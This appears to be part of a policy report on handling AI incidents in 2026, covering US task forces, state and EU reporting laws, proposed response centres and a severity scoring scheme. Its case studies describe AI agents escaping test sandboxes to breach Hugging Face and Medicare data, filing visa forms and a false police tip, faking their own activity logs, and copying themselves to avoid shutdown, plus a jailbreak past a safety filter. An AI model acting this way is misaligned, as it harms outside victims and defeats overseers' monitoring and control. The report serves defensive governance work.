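The White House assigned follow-up on the accord to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are Emil Michael, a senior technology official at the Department of War; Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. The task force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it has to rely on persuasion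 or on the powers of its members' agencies.

Anthropic's visa applications prompted what *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes as the task force's first action. In October, the task force's leaders told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. They warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

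"Immediately" could count from the event or from the moment a developer discovers it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that, in the Philadelphia case, Anthropic did not notice the false homicide tip until late September. A duty that began at discovery would therefore have cut only a week or two from the 81 days it took to tell the police, and Anthropic could not have met a duty that began with the event without better monitoring.

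At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Michael was assigned to design a process for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

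The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. It defines control incidents and near misses, so it covers events outside ordinary cybersecurity, such as the visa applications. For developers, the practices include being able to stop an agent quickly, keeping evidence, working with affected parties and notifying the government.

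It also asks each developer to open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Such channels would have helped Hugging Face while it was looking for its attacker in July, but the company would still have had to write to each developer separately and hope that each one searched its records.

By 12 November Michael was reporting progress towards national reporting standards. THE Journal's *U.S. AI Task Force Tackles Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) describes that day's meeting as a discussion that produced no rule on who must report, what counts as an incident or how soon a report is due. The task force also discussed encouraging infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. This approach is softer than the warning developers received a month earlier, and operators are more likely to report early if officials stick to it.

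### Who does what

The table shows who handles each part of an incident. Intake means receiving reports, and follow-up means investigating the cause afterwards and making sure others learn from it. A dash means the function is not part of the body's known role.

| Body | Intake | Analysis | Containment | Warning | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | Voluntary reports of cyber attacks; control incidents since October 2026 | Cyber attacks | Advice to victims | Cyber threats | Exercises and guidance |
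| Software Engineering Institute | Flaws in AI products | Flaws in AI products | Coordinates repairs with makers | Public notices | Published lessons |
| AI-ISAC (no launch date as of February 2026) | Planned | Planned | – | Planned | – |
| Frontier Model Forum | From members | – | – | To members | – |
| Treasury clearinghouse (ordered in 2026) | Software flaws | Checks findings | Decides which patches go first | – | – |
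| NIST and NSA | Control incidents, with CISA | – | – | – | Guidance |
| Super Intelligence Force | Process still in design | – | – | Occasional statements | General report on AI risk |
| Auditors under the accord (due by 31 December) | – | – | – | – | Check on controls |
| The developer involved | Its own monitoring and outside reports | Its own records | Its own models | If it chooses | Its own investigation |

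Incidents can be reported to many different bodies, which is itself a problem. A developer following the October practices could report to NIST, the NSA or CISA, and Michael's process may add another recipient. In Europe, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI told that office about the Hugging Face breach, but Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient. These bodies could agree to share reports, but a victim who does not know which developer is responsible would still have no obvious place to report.

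Analysis is weaker because no body in the table routinely compares the victim's records with the developer's. The Software Engineering Institute probably has the skills to do this, but it would need developers to cooperate.

Containment is the largest gap. Developers can stop the models they run, but everyone else in the table can only advise or arrange repairs to ordinary software. Nobody is responsible for coordinating a shutdown when an incident involves several developers, or for tracking down copies of stolen weights. The Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, but that was a trade measure and would be poorly suited to an emergency that develops within hours.

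Warnings are issued about software flaws and to members of the developers' forum, but the government has improvised for other dangers. On 3 December, the White House used its statement on the accord to say that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The statement may have calmed people, but a bank with old encryption keys would also want to know which ones to replace and by when. CERT/CC's advisories gave that kind of instruction.

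Follow-up after an incident depends mostly on the developer involved. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current rules do not reliably ensure that anyone reports incidents, investigates them independently or uses them to improve safety across the industry. Even in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI chose which dates the outside researchers examined. An investigator with its own mandate could have started with the sighting in May.

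## Proposals for a dedicated AI response centre

Since 2024, policy researchers have proposed several ways to fill the gaps that existing bodies leave. The earliest proposal was for a place to report incidents. Later researchers wanted a centre that could also investigate them, warn the President or exchange secrets with developers.

### From collecting reports to handling a crisis

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), written for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, proposes that Congress set up a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub. Companies, researchers, whistleblowers and members of the public could all report to the hub, and the law would protect whistleblowers from retaliation. The form would require very little information, and reporters could choose to give their names only to the hub's staff. Those who let the hub share a redacted version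 of their report would get fuller or earlier access to other people's reports.

The authors had in mind the confidential reporting system for US aviation, which NASA runs as a neutral third party for the aviation regulator. They wanted a neutral host for the hub too, and chose NIST because it regulates nobody. They doubted that CISA had the expertise to deal with biological weapons or algorithmic discrimination. The hub would cost $10–25 million a year. Its staff could follow up credible threats and alert other departments, but its main purpose was to give agencies data for standards and rules. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* also distinguishes reporting incidents from responding to them.

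*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a later memo from the Federation of American Scientists, adds a crisis role. It proposes "CAISI+", a much larger version of the safety institute CAISI that would remain within the Commerce Department. Its director would be the President's principal adviser on AI risks and could call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with the $10 million CAISI had in mid-2025. Part of the money would buy a secure computing cluster, cut off from outside networks, where staff could examine a developer's model weights without exposing them to theft.

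The memo explains how a warning would reach the President, but not how news of an incident would reach CAISI+. It provides for an emergency directorate, but its staffing plan divides all its posts among research, security testing, policy and support. It also suggests building up testing before the full emergency service.

*After Mythos*, a 2026 memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes calling in most of the emergency experts only when needed. A council, REACT, would convene a reserve corps of experts with security clearances once an incident passed a set level of severity. The Director of National Intelligence's office would combine classified intelligence with what CAISI learned from industry. Like CERT/CC, the council could draw on outside specialists, but the memo includes no equivalent of the few CERT/CC staff who answered the phones and knew which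 specialists to call.

A dispute over Anthropic's Mythos prompted a different design. On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of it with more safeguards. Anthropic objected that the reason was a single narrow jailbreak, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) blames the confusion on the lack of shared facts and standard procedures, and proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center. Developers and intelligence agencies would use it to exchange classified information about people trying to misuse models, starting with biological weapons. The center would borrow its legal safeguards from the National Counterterrorism Center. Officials could not use what companies shared to punish them, and companies that took part in good faith would have a legal safe harbour limiting their liability.

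In *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, 2026), Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler of the charity Good Ancestors propose adding AI incidents to the Australian government's existing crisis framework rather than creating a new agency. The framework assigns a lead minister and a coordinator to each kind of hazard. Their plan would list possible responses, such as restricting a model or rolling back a service, and specify in advance who could authorise each.

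### What would count as an incident

A centre needs a rule for what developers must report, and the person applying it may be a tired engineer working at night. Croxton and colleagues adopted the OECD's definitions, which cover harms that have happened and events that could plausibly lead to harm. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, objects that "could plausibly" takes too long to judge. For example, a developer might learn that somebody will use its system to strengthen an attack that floods a water treatment plant's computers with traffic. The people on call may know nothing about water plants, which would make it hard for them to judge quickly whether the attack could plausibly lead to harm.

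Ortega wants developers to do most of this thinking before they release a model, by writing a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no national security risk. The case might begin with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the model cannot help a technical user who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Each narrower claim would be backed by evidence, such as an experiment in which novices with the model did no better than novices without it. Ortega then defines an incident as "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case".

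The definition includes near misses, so an event can qualify even if nobody is hurt. Ortega compares this with nuclear power, where a utility had to report in 2024 that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, even though there was no sign of a meltdown.

The weakness of this definition is that developers write the claims, so a developer that promises little has little to report, as Ortega concedes. The suggested fix is for the government to review each case and insist on broad claims such as "this AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk". But a claim that broad leaves the engineer on call to judge what is unacceptable, which was the problem with the OECD's wording. Ortega also does not say how much evidence it takes to "weaken" a claim. The definition would probably work best for narrow technical claims that a single counterexample can disprove.

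The other designs are even vaguer. Rosen and Covino do not say how severe an incident must be before REACT meets. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had set working criteria for escalating an incident beyond the national level either.

### Ortega's spear-phishing case

Ortega illustrates the regime with a hypothetical attack on an electricity grid:

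1. Before release, the developer writes its national security case. It admits that the model is capable of helping with a cyber attack, but claims that the safeguards resist jailbreaks and that the model therefore poses no cyber threat.
2. After release, the developer discovers that somebody has used the model to prepare spear-phishing, which means deceptive messages tailored to particular people, in this case the grid's employees. It checks its records, sees that the claim about safeguards no longer holds, and concludes that this is an incident.
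3. Six hours after the discovery, the developer rings the government agency's emergency line. The limit is 24 hours. It describes the attack, passes on what it knows about the attacker and reports that it has blocked the attacker's internet addresses.
4. The agency warns the grid operator, confirms that the attack has not yet happened and makes sure that employees are protected. It gives the attacker's details to law enforcement.
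5. Twenty days after the report, with the danger over, the agency investigates the cause. It obtains the full record of what the attacker typed and what the model produced. The record reveals a new jailbreak that got past Llama Guard, a smaller model that screens inputs and outputs. Investigators then vary the prompts to learn which parts of them mattered.
6. The agency orders changes. This developer, and any other that does not test for spear-phishing, must add it to its national security case. Developers must also test future models against prompts based on the jailbreak before they release them.

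A response centre is most useful at the fourth step, because a developer is unlikely to know whom to ring at a grid operator in the middle of the night. But the scenario makes the centre's job easy, because the developer itself finds the misuse before any damage is done and already has a suspect.

The 20-day wait is a mistake. The developer has blocked one attacker's addresses, but nobody has identified the jailbreak. Until somebody does, anyone else who knows it can use it on this model, and perhaps on other models that rely on the same filter. The agency should look for the jailbreak on the first day and warn other developers as soon as it finds it. The new tests would catch this jailbreak and close variants, but attackers would look for others, so Ortega's conclusion that the tests would prevent similar attacks is too optimistic.

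### Powers and evidence

Ortega's agency would have two legal powers. It could demand access to records and models to find the cause of an incident, and order developers to improve their security. It could use these powers only after the emergency was over. During the emergency the agency "coordinates", but one of Ortega's examples of good containment depended on the authority to give orders: the closing of US airspace within an hour of the first crash on 11 September 2001. A bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

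Ortega's evidence comes from other dangerous industries. US nuclear plants must report incidents within one to 24 hours, depending on severity. Laboratories have 24 hours to report an escaped organism, and airlines must report accidents immediately. These rules suggest that a 24-hour deadline is practical once a company knows what happened. They are less helpful for incidents involving an AI agent of unknown origin, because nuclear regulators know where every reactor is and crash investigators usually know who owned the aircraft. Lessons can also take years to become rules. A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in 1975 led to new fire safety rules in 1980.

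Better evidence comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel of officials and company experts that began investigating computer incidents in 2022. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, examines the board's record. In 2023, state-backed Chinese hackers got into US government e-mail accounts through Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft at first published the wrong explanation of how they had done it. The board's April 2024 report blamed the breach on a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors".

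But the board's members worked part-time and could not compel anyone to cooperate, and the board completed only three major investigations. Companies became reluctant to share information during its inquiry into Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into telephone networks, and the administration dismissed the members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues therefore propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time members, the power to subpoena records, and legal protection for companies that cooperate. The Microsoft case is good evidence that outsiders can correct a company's account of its own failure, but it took most of a year, so a review board would have to work alongside an emergency service.

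Egan and colleagues rely on existing bodies for the emergency itself. They want AI companies to join the planned AI-ISAC and help rewrite CISA's playbooks. They also want regular exercises, including stress tests like those regulators set for banks.

| Design | Trigger | Main functions | Host | Powers | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Hub (2024) | Any AI incident or hazard, on the OECD's definitions | Collect, analyse and share reports | NIST | None; reports are voluntary | Reporting systems for aviation and software flaws |
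| CAISI+ | Severe AI-driven threat to national security | Test models, warn the President, do research | Commerce Department | Left for later study | CAISI's testing record; expert warnings |
| National security case regime (2025) | Event that weakens a claim in the case | Receive notice, coordinate containment, investigate | Unnamed government agency | Demand access and order security changes, after the emergency | Nuclear power, aviation and life sciences |
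| AI Security Review Board (2025) | Criteria still to be written | Investigate afterwards and publish findings | Unspecified | Subpoena | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| REACT council (2026) | Severity thresholds, not yet set | Convene experts to assess threats and response plans | Unspecified | None specified | Abilities of Mythos and similar models |
| AI Threat Fusion Center (2026) | None; it works continuously | Exchange classified threat information, test models, relay warnings | Left open | None over developers | Mythos dispute; National Counterterrorism Center |
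| Australian AI crisis plan (2026) | Frontier AI involved in a threat to public safety or national security | Bring together developers, data centre operators and experts | Existing crisis framework | Still to be clarified | China's emergency plan |

The Australian argument has the weakest evidence. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyber attacks, and national guidelines set severity levels and a four-phase response, but Grundy and Sadler cite no incident in which China has used them. China also starts from a different position because it requires providers of generative AI models that could sway public opinion to register them and pass a security assessment before release (*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, 2025). Chinese officials should therefore already know something about a model when it fails.

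### A new body or the existing ones

The main objection to a new centre comes from people who already share information about threats. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the response to the planned AI-ISAC from the technology industry's ISAC (IT-ISAC), treats AI as one of many tools that attackers use. There is no separate ISAC for phishing or for custom malware, and members need one picture of all the threats they face. The government could already pass on what it knows about AI threats through existing trusted channels. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre might compete with it for members and attention, but its point about duplication is fair.

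Grundy and Sadler reply that many AI emergencies involve no attack on a computer. When a model coaches somebody through making a biological weapon, every system may be working as its owners intended. When a model copies itself to avoid shutdown, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour rather than from an intruder. Officials who treat either case as a cyber incident will bring in the wrong people, who will follow the wrong playbook. For the biological case, Apollo Research's *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025), a summary of Ortega's proposal, suggests bringing together specialists in AI security, biological weapons and pandemics. An ordinary cyber team would lack most of these specialists.

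The incidents of 2026 give each side some support. Most were break-ins, and cybersecurity staff were the right people to repair the damage at Hugging Face and Services Australia. But Hoefer reports that the State Department processed none of Anthropic's visa applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. A cyber team would have had nothing to fix there, although somebody still had to find out why the agents had used a live government website and whether they were using others.

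IT-ISAC's argument assumes that the attacker has chosen AI as a tool. It holds when criminals use a chatbot to write malware, but not when an AI agent attacks without being told to. But Grundy and Sadler's reply does not show that a country needs a new agency, and they do not ask for one. An existing cyber centre could keep its phone line and contacts, widen its definition of an incident, and add staff who understand models and know whom to call at each developer.

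Industry has also offered to do part of this work. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Participating companies would have to disclose certain incidents involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The exchange would also set deadlines, such as 72 hours for telling customers, and look for patterns across incidents, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These commitments would go further than what most developers promised before 2026, but they would bind only the companies that joined.

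### How the designs would have handled Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a hard case for all of these designs. For days, neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, and most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. GovAI notes that California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

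The reporting hub proposed in 2024 would at least have given Hugging Face somewhere to report. The hub's staff could then have asked each developer to search its records, but any developer could have refused. None of the later designs clearly includes the power to make every developer search while the attacker is still unknown. Ortega's agency could demand records only after the emergency, and mainly from a developer it had already identified.

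CAISI+ could have told the President that an unidentified AI system was breaking into companies, but only if someone had reported the break-ins to it. Its testers might not have recognised the model, because CAISI's agreements with developers seem to cover only models meant for release, as Rosen and Covino point out. REACT's members would first have had to decide whether a break-in that the victim had already contained was severe enough to justify a meeting.

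Hersman's proposed centre would not have handled this case, because it would deal with people who misuse models and leave ordinary AI cybersecurity incidents to the ISACs. It also would not collect companies' proprietary information, and in this case the evidence linking the attacker to the victim was in OpenAI's internal files and the name of one of its servers.

The Australian plan would have given officials a list of developers to ring, but no authority over a model running in the United States. Grundy and Sadler recognise this and ask for direct lines to foreign governments, especially the American one. Their plan is better suited to the Medicare breach, because contacts agreed in advance would have kept OpenAI's message from going to a public inbox.

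A review board could have demanded OpenAI's records from May and early July, but only after the attack.

Ortega's 24-hour deadline would have made almost no difference, because OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. The definition of an incident could have mattered much more. Ortega requires national security cases only for publicly released models, but mentions that developers could also write them for models they use internally. If OpenAI had written one for its test models and claimed that they could not reach the internet, the team that saw an agent online in late May would have had a reportable incident well before the break-in. The team would still have had to recognise what it had seen and tell whoever was responsible for reporting.

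## Receiving and sorting incident reports

Once somebody decides to report an AI incident, the staff who receive the report usually have to sort it before anyone knows what happened.

### Who files and what to ask them

California already has a small system for reporting frontier AI incidents. SB 53, the state's law on frontier models, requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to accept reports of a "critical safety incident". Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially. The form must ask for the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether the incident involved a model in internal use, according to the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's law lists the same four items, according to IRMI. Cal OES must review reports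 from developers, but reviewing those from the public is optional.

A short form is sensible, but this one suits developers better than victims. Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it, so it could hardly have explained why the event met a legal definition or said whether the developer was using the model internally. A centre should first ask whether the attack is still going on, which outside addresses and accounts appear in the records, who else knows, and whom to call at night. The reporter could leave everything else blank.

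Victims, developers, developers' employees and outside researchers each hold part of the evidence about an incident. SB 53 deals with employees' reports under a separate part of state law, and the Attorney General will publish yearly summaries of them. A centre would do better to keep all these reports in one file, because an employee may know that the company noticed something weeks earlier, and that account may be the only sign that the incident began before the date the developer gave.

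### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA gave American developers a common vocabulary. They mainly concern highly capable agents that developers train or test on long tasks with little supervision. Developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and should therefore give them only the access a task needs and send any network traffic through a monitored gateway.

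A control incident occurs when an AI agent breaches its operator's limits without being instructed to. Those limits may be implicit, so Anthropic's agents going onto the State Department's live website would count even if nobody had told them to stay off it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

An incident is a control incident if an AI system causes it, and a cybersecurity incident if a computer system or its information is the target. The Hugging Face breach was both. The visa applications were only a control incident, and a human thief who copied a developer's weights would cause only a cybersecurity incident.

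The agencies define "uninstructed" to exclude any action that an attacker directed. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file and an agent follows them. The agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so those actions do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. This makes sense for working out what went wrong, because an agent that follows an attacker's instructions needs a different remedy from one that breaks into a system unprompted.

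Sorting reports by kind of incident is much less useful on the first day. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face wrote on 16 July that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. Nobody outside OpenAI could have known that no human had ordered the attack. A centre should accept a report without asking which kind of incident it is, and settle that later from the developer's records.

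The agencies' descriptions of control incidents also differ slightly. In a press statement, NSA (2026) describes them as having "real-world impacts", whereas the practices include events that stay inside the developer's systems. A developer relying on the press statement might not report an agent that disabled its own monitoring but reached nothing outside those systems. Like NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident, both descriptions leave out the discovery that a released model can help someone build a weapon, so a centre would need a separate category for that.

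### What developers must report, and how fast

Binding reporting duties come from the states and the European Union, and they differ in what they cover and in their deadlines.

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Critical safety incidents, mostly involving death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police |
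| New York, RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | A state office |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

New York's 72-hour deadline is the most obvious difference from California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. When the deadline starts also matters. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered incidents that a company reasonably believed had happened as well as confirmed ones, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). That would stop a company from delaying its report until it finished investigating. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, as Davis Polk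 notes, after lawmakers had planned to bring most of its language into line with California's. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's law defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show they comply, sets the deadlines. In the version published in July 2025, a developer that learns its model was involved has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60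 days of the incident's resolution.

The code's five-day category includes the theft of model weights. In California, a developer whose weights are stolen must report the theft itself only if it results in death or bodily injury. This is a serious gap, because a response centre can do the most in the days before anyone uses the stolen copy. California's 24-hour rule has a similar flaw, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, most of which require that someone has already been hurt.

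If the Medicare breach had been reportable, shorter deadlines would have made some difference. A 72-hour limit counted from OpenAI's written record of 12 August would have expired by 15 August, and a 15-day limit by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia. But a report to California might not have reached the victim. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments or the organisations affected.

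### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. A spokesperson later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly did not apply. Two of these, the theft of weights and the loss of control of a model, require a death or injury, and nobody was killed or injured. The third, catastrophic harm, requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and the breach fell far below that threshold.

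The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the OpenAI incident falls into this category. The law excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that test was designed to measure hacking. Mission Local reports that METR found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Those findings came out in late August, after the hearing.

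Officials might still have decided that the faked logs did not show enough extra risk of catastrophe. But the case shows why it is dangerous to decide whether an event counts before anyone has seen the evidence. A centre should be able to accept a provisional report and reclassify it later.

OpenAI opposed an earlier, stricter California bill but has since asked the state to widen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the company's proposed definition of a serious incident as conduct that could bypass an outside party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". This definition would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the Medicare one, in which the agent retrieved non-public data. It would not cover the visa forms or the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the agents used public forms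 and took no confidential information. In November, the California governor's office's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also recommended expanding incident reporting, but the recommendations are not yet law.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, GovAI, a research organisation, published a brief on the gaps in state and EU rules. Its first two recommendations would widen what developers have to report:

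1. Include near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Try out safe harbours, which are legal promises not to use a good-faith report against the reporter, to encourage early and candid reports.
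7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Reports of near misses and internal use matter most for a response centre. These two categories would have covered OpenAI's sighting of an agent online in late May. Internal use also needs clearer rules than California's. The state's reporting form has a question about internal use, but its harm thresholds exclude nearly everything that happened in 2026.

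The recommendation on keeping data matters because OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by going back through old runs, which it could not have done if it had deleted the records. Better attribution would help a victim who has found an intruder and wants to know whom to call. GovAI's brief is weaker on what happens once reports arrive, when somebody has to decide which near misses need a call that night. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) treats sorting incident information as one of the choices California still has to make in carrying out SB 53.

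### Checking a report

A report from a developer is fairly easy to authenticate if the centre already has named contacts there. Staff call back on a number they held before the report arrived and ask for the records that support its main claim. When a report comes from a stranger, staff have to check that the sender speaks for the organisation they claim to represent and that the traces are real. An Anthropic model has sent a false tip through a public police form, so staff should expect some messages to come from AI agents.

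Staff should make the first call without waiting to verify the report. If a victim says that an attack is continuing, they can call the likely developers while a colleague examines the evidence, provided they make clear that the report is unconfirmed. A false alarm takes up an hour or so of a few engineers' time, which does much less harm than leaving a real intrusion alone overnight.

Staff also have to notice when two reports describe the same event. Partly for this reason, CISA changed its cyber incident form in November 2026 to ask for more detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The changes should also cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to take first (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). An AI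 centre would need a similar list of what agents do, such as leaving messages for one another or looking for test answers.

### Scoring severity

The federal practices call for each developer to set up its own severity scoring and leave a common scale to future work. Until one exists, two companies could give the same event quite different scores. Scoring is difficult partly because the same fault can be trivial or dangerous depending on where it occurs. Microsoft's guidance on incident response gives the example of a model that produces inaccurate trivia in one setting and inaccurate medical advice in another.

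The scale below is only an illustration. Staff score each column from 0 to 3 and add up the scores. When facts are missing, they score the worst case that the evidence reasonably supports.

| Score | Harm so far | Spread | Reversibility | Still going on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None outside the developer | Developer's own systems | Nothing to undo | Stopped, cause fixed |
| 1 | Nuisance or minor cost | One outside organisation | Routine work can undo it | Stopped, cause not yet fixed |
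| 2 | Secrets exposed or services disrupted | Several organisations | Some effects are permanent | May be continuing or could restart |
| 3 | Death, serious injury or loss of an essential service | Many organisations, or anyone can repeat it | Nobody can undo the main effect | Continuing |

Reports with a total score of 3 or less can wait until the next working day. For a total of 4 to 7, staff call the developer and anyone affected the same day. For 8 or more, they wake the duty leader and contact every developer that might be involved. A report that scores 3 for harm or reversibility gets this top-level response whatever its total. Stolen weights would therefore get an immediate response even before anyone had misused them, because nobody can get the copy back.

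Here are the Hugging Face breach, scored at three points, and the visa applications:

| Event | Harm | Spread | Reversibility | Still going on? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: OpenAI team sees an agent online, late May | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Hugging Face: victim announces the breach, 16 July | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Hugging Face: OpenAI shuts down the last version, 29 July | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
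| Visa applications: Anthropic discloses them, October | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the hole, but nobody knew who the attacker was or whether it had other victims. That uncertainty raises the score to 8, high enough for the centre to ask every developer to search its records. By the end of the month the harm was the same, but the score had fallen because OpenAI had identified and stopped the agents. Staff should therefore rescore a case whenever they learn something important.

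The May sighting is harder to score. It gets a 4 on this scale, though it would have got zero on one based on harm alone. A 4 is enough for a phone call the same day, but it is only one point more than a batch of unprocessed visa forms gets. The scale doesn't measure where an incident is heading, so an experienced person should be able to raise a score and record why. The score for the false homicide tip should be raised in the same way, since the tip was harmless only by luck.

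Japan's AI Safety Institute uses two other criteria, observability and controllability, which mean roughly whether people can see what a system is doing and whether they can contain it. These would be a useful check on the last column. An agent that is still running is much less urgent if its developer can watch it and switch it off than if nobody can find it.

The centre uses the score to set how fast it acts and the type of incident to choose who does the work. Control incidents should go to someone who understands models and has contacts at the developer, and break-ins also need the national cyber team. One named person should stay responsible for the whole case. Otherwise, the Hugging Face breach would have belonged to two teams, and each might have waited for the other.

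### The cost of over-reporting

A wide definition of an incident produces more reports that staff must read. Apollo Research compares the trade-off to one faced by a company's cybersecurity team. The team misses attacks if its definition is too narrow and does unnecessary work if it is too wide. A complicated definition gives attackers more time while staff decide whether it applies.

How many reports the centre would receive is uncertain. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. A thousand reports over three months would be about 11 a day. CERT/CC handled far more calls and messages than that each day in 1995, so a small centre could probably handle that many.

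Near misses could far outnumber actual incidents, since an agent under test may try to get past an access restriction many times an hour, and each attempt might count as a near miss. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests because there is so much data to review. If those monitors forwarded every alert to the centre, its staff would soon stop reading them carefully.

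Reporting also takes up developers' time, often when the same engineers are trying to stop the incident. Electricity and water companies already have this problem with cyber attacks. One incident can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to AMPYX CYBER's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026). A developer with customers in California, New York and Europe will soon be in a similar position. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing California to accept compliance with federal rules or guidance that it judges at least as strict. A single form that every authority accepted would save more time.

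Missing a report can do much more harm than reading an unnecessary one, as the sighting in May showed, so the better choice is to define reportable incidents widely and vary how much work each report takes. Developers would call immediately about anything that had reached an outside system or that they could not stop, and fill in the details later. They would report other near misses monthly, as counts by type, and write a full account only when an agent had done something new or had got past a control that the developer was relying on. An agent that reached the internet from a sealed test environment would require an immediate call, even if it had not yet done any damage.

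## Access to models, logs and staff during an incident

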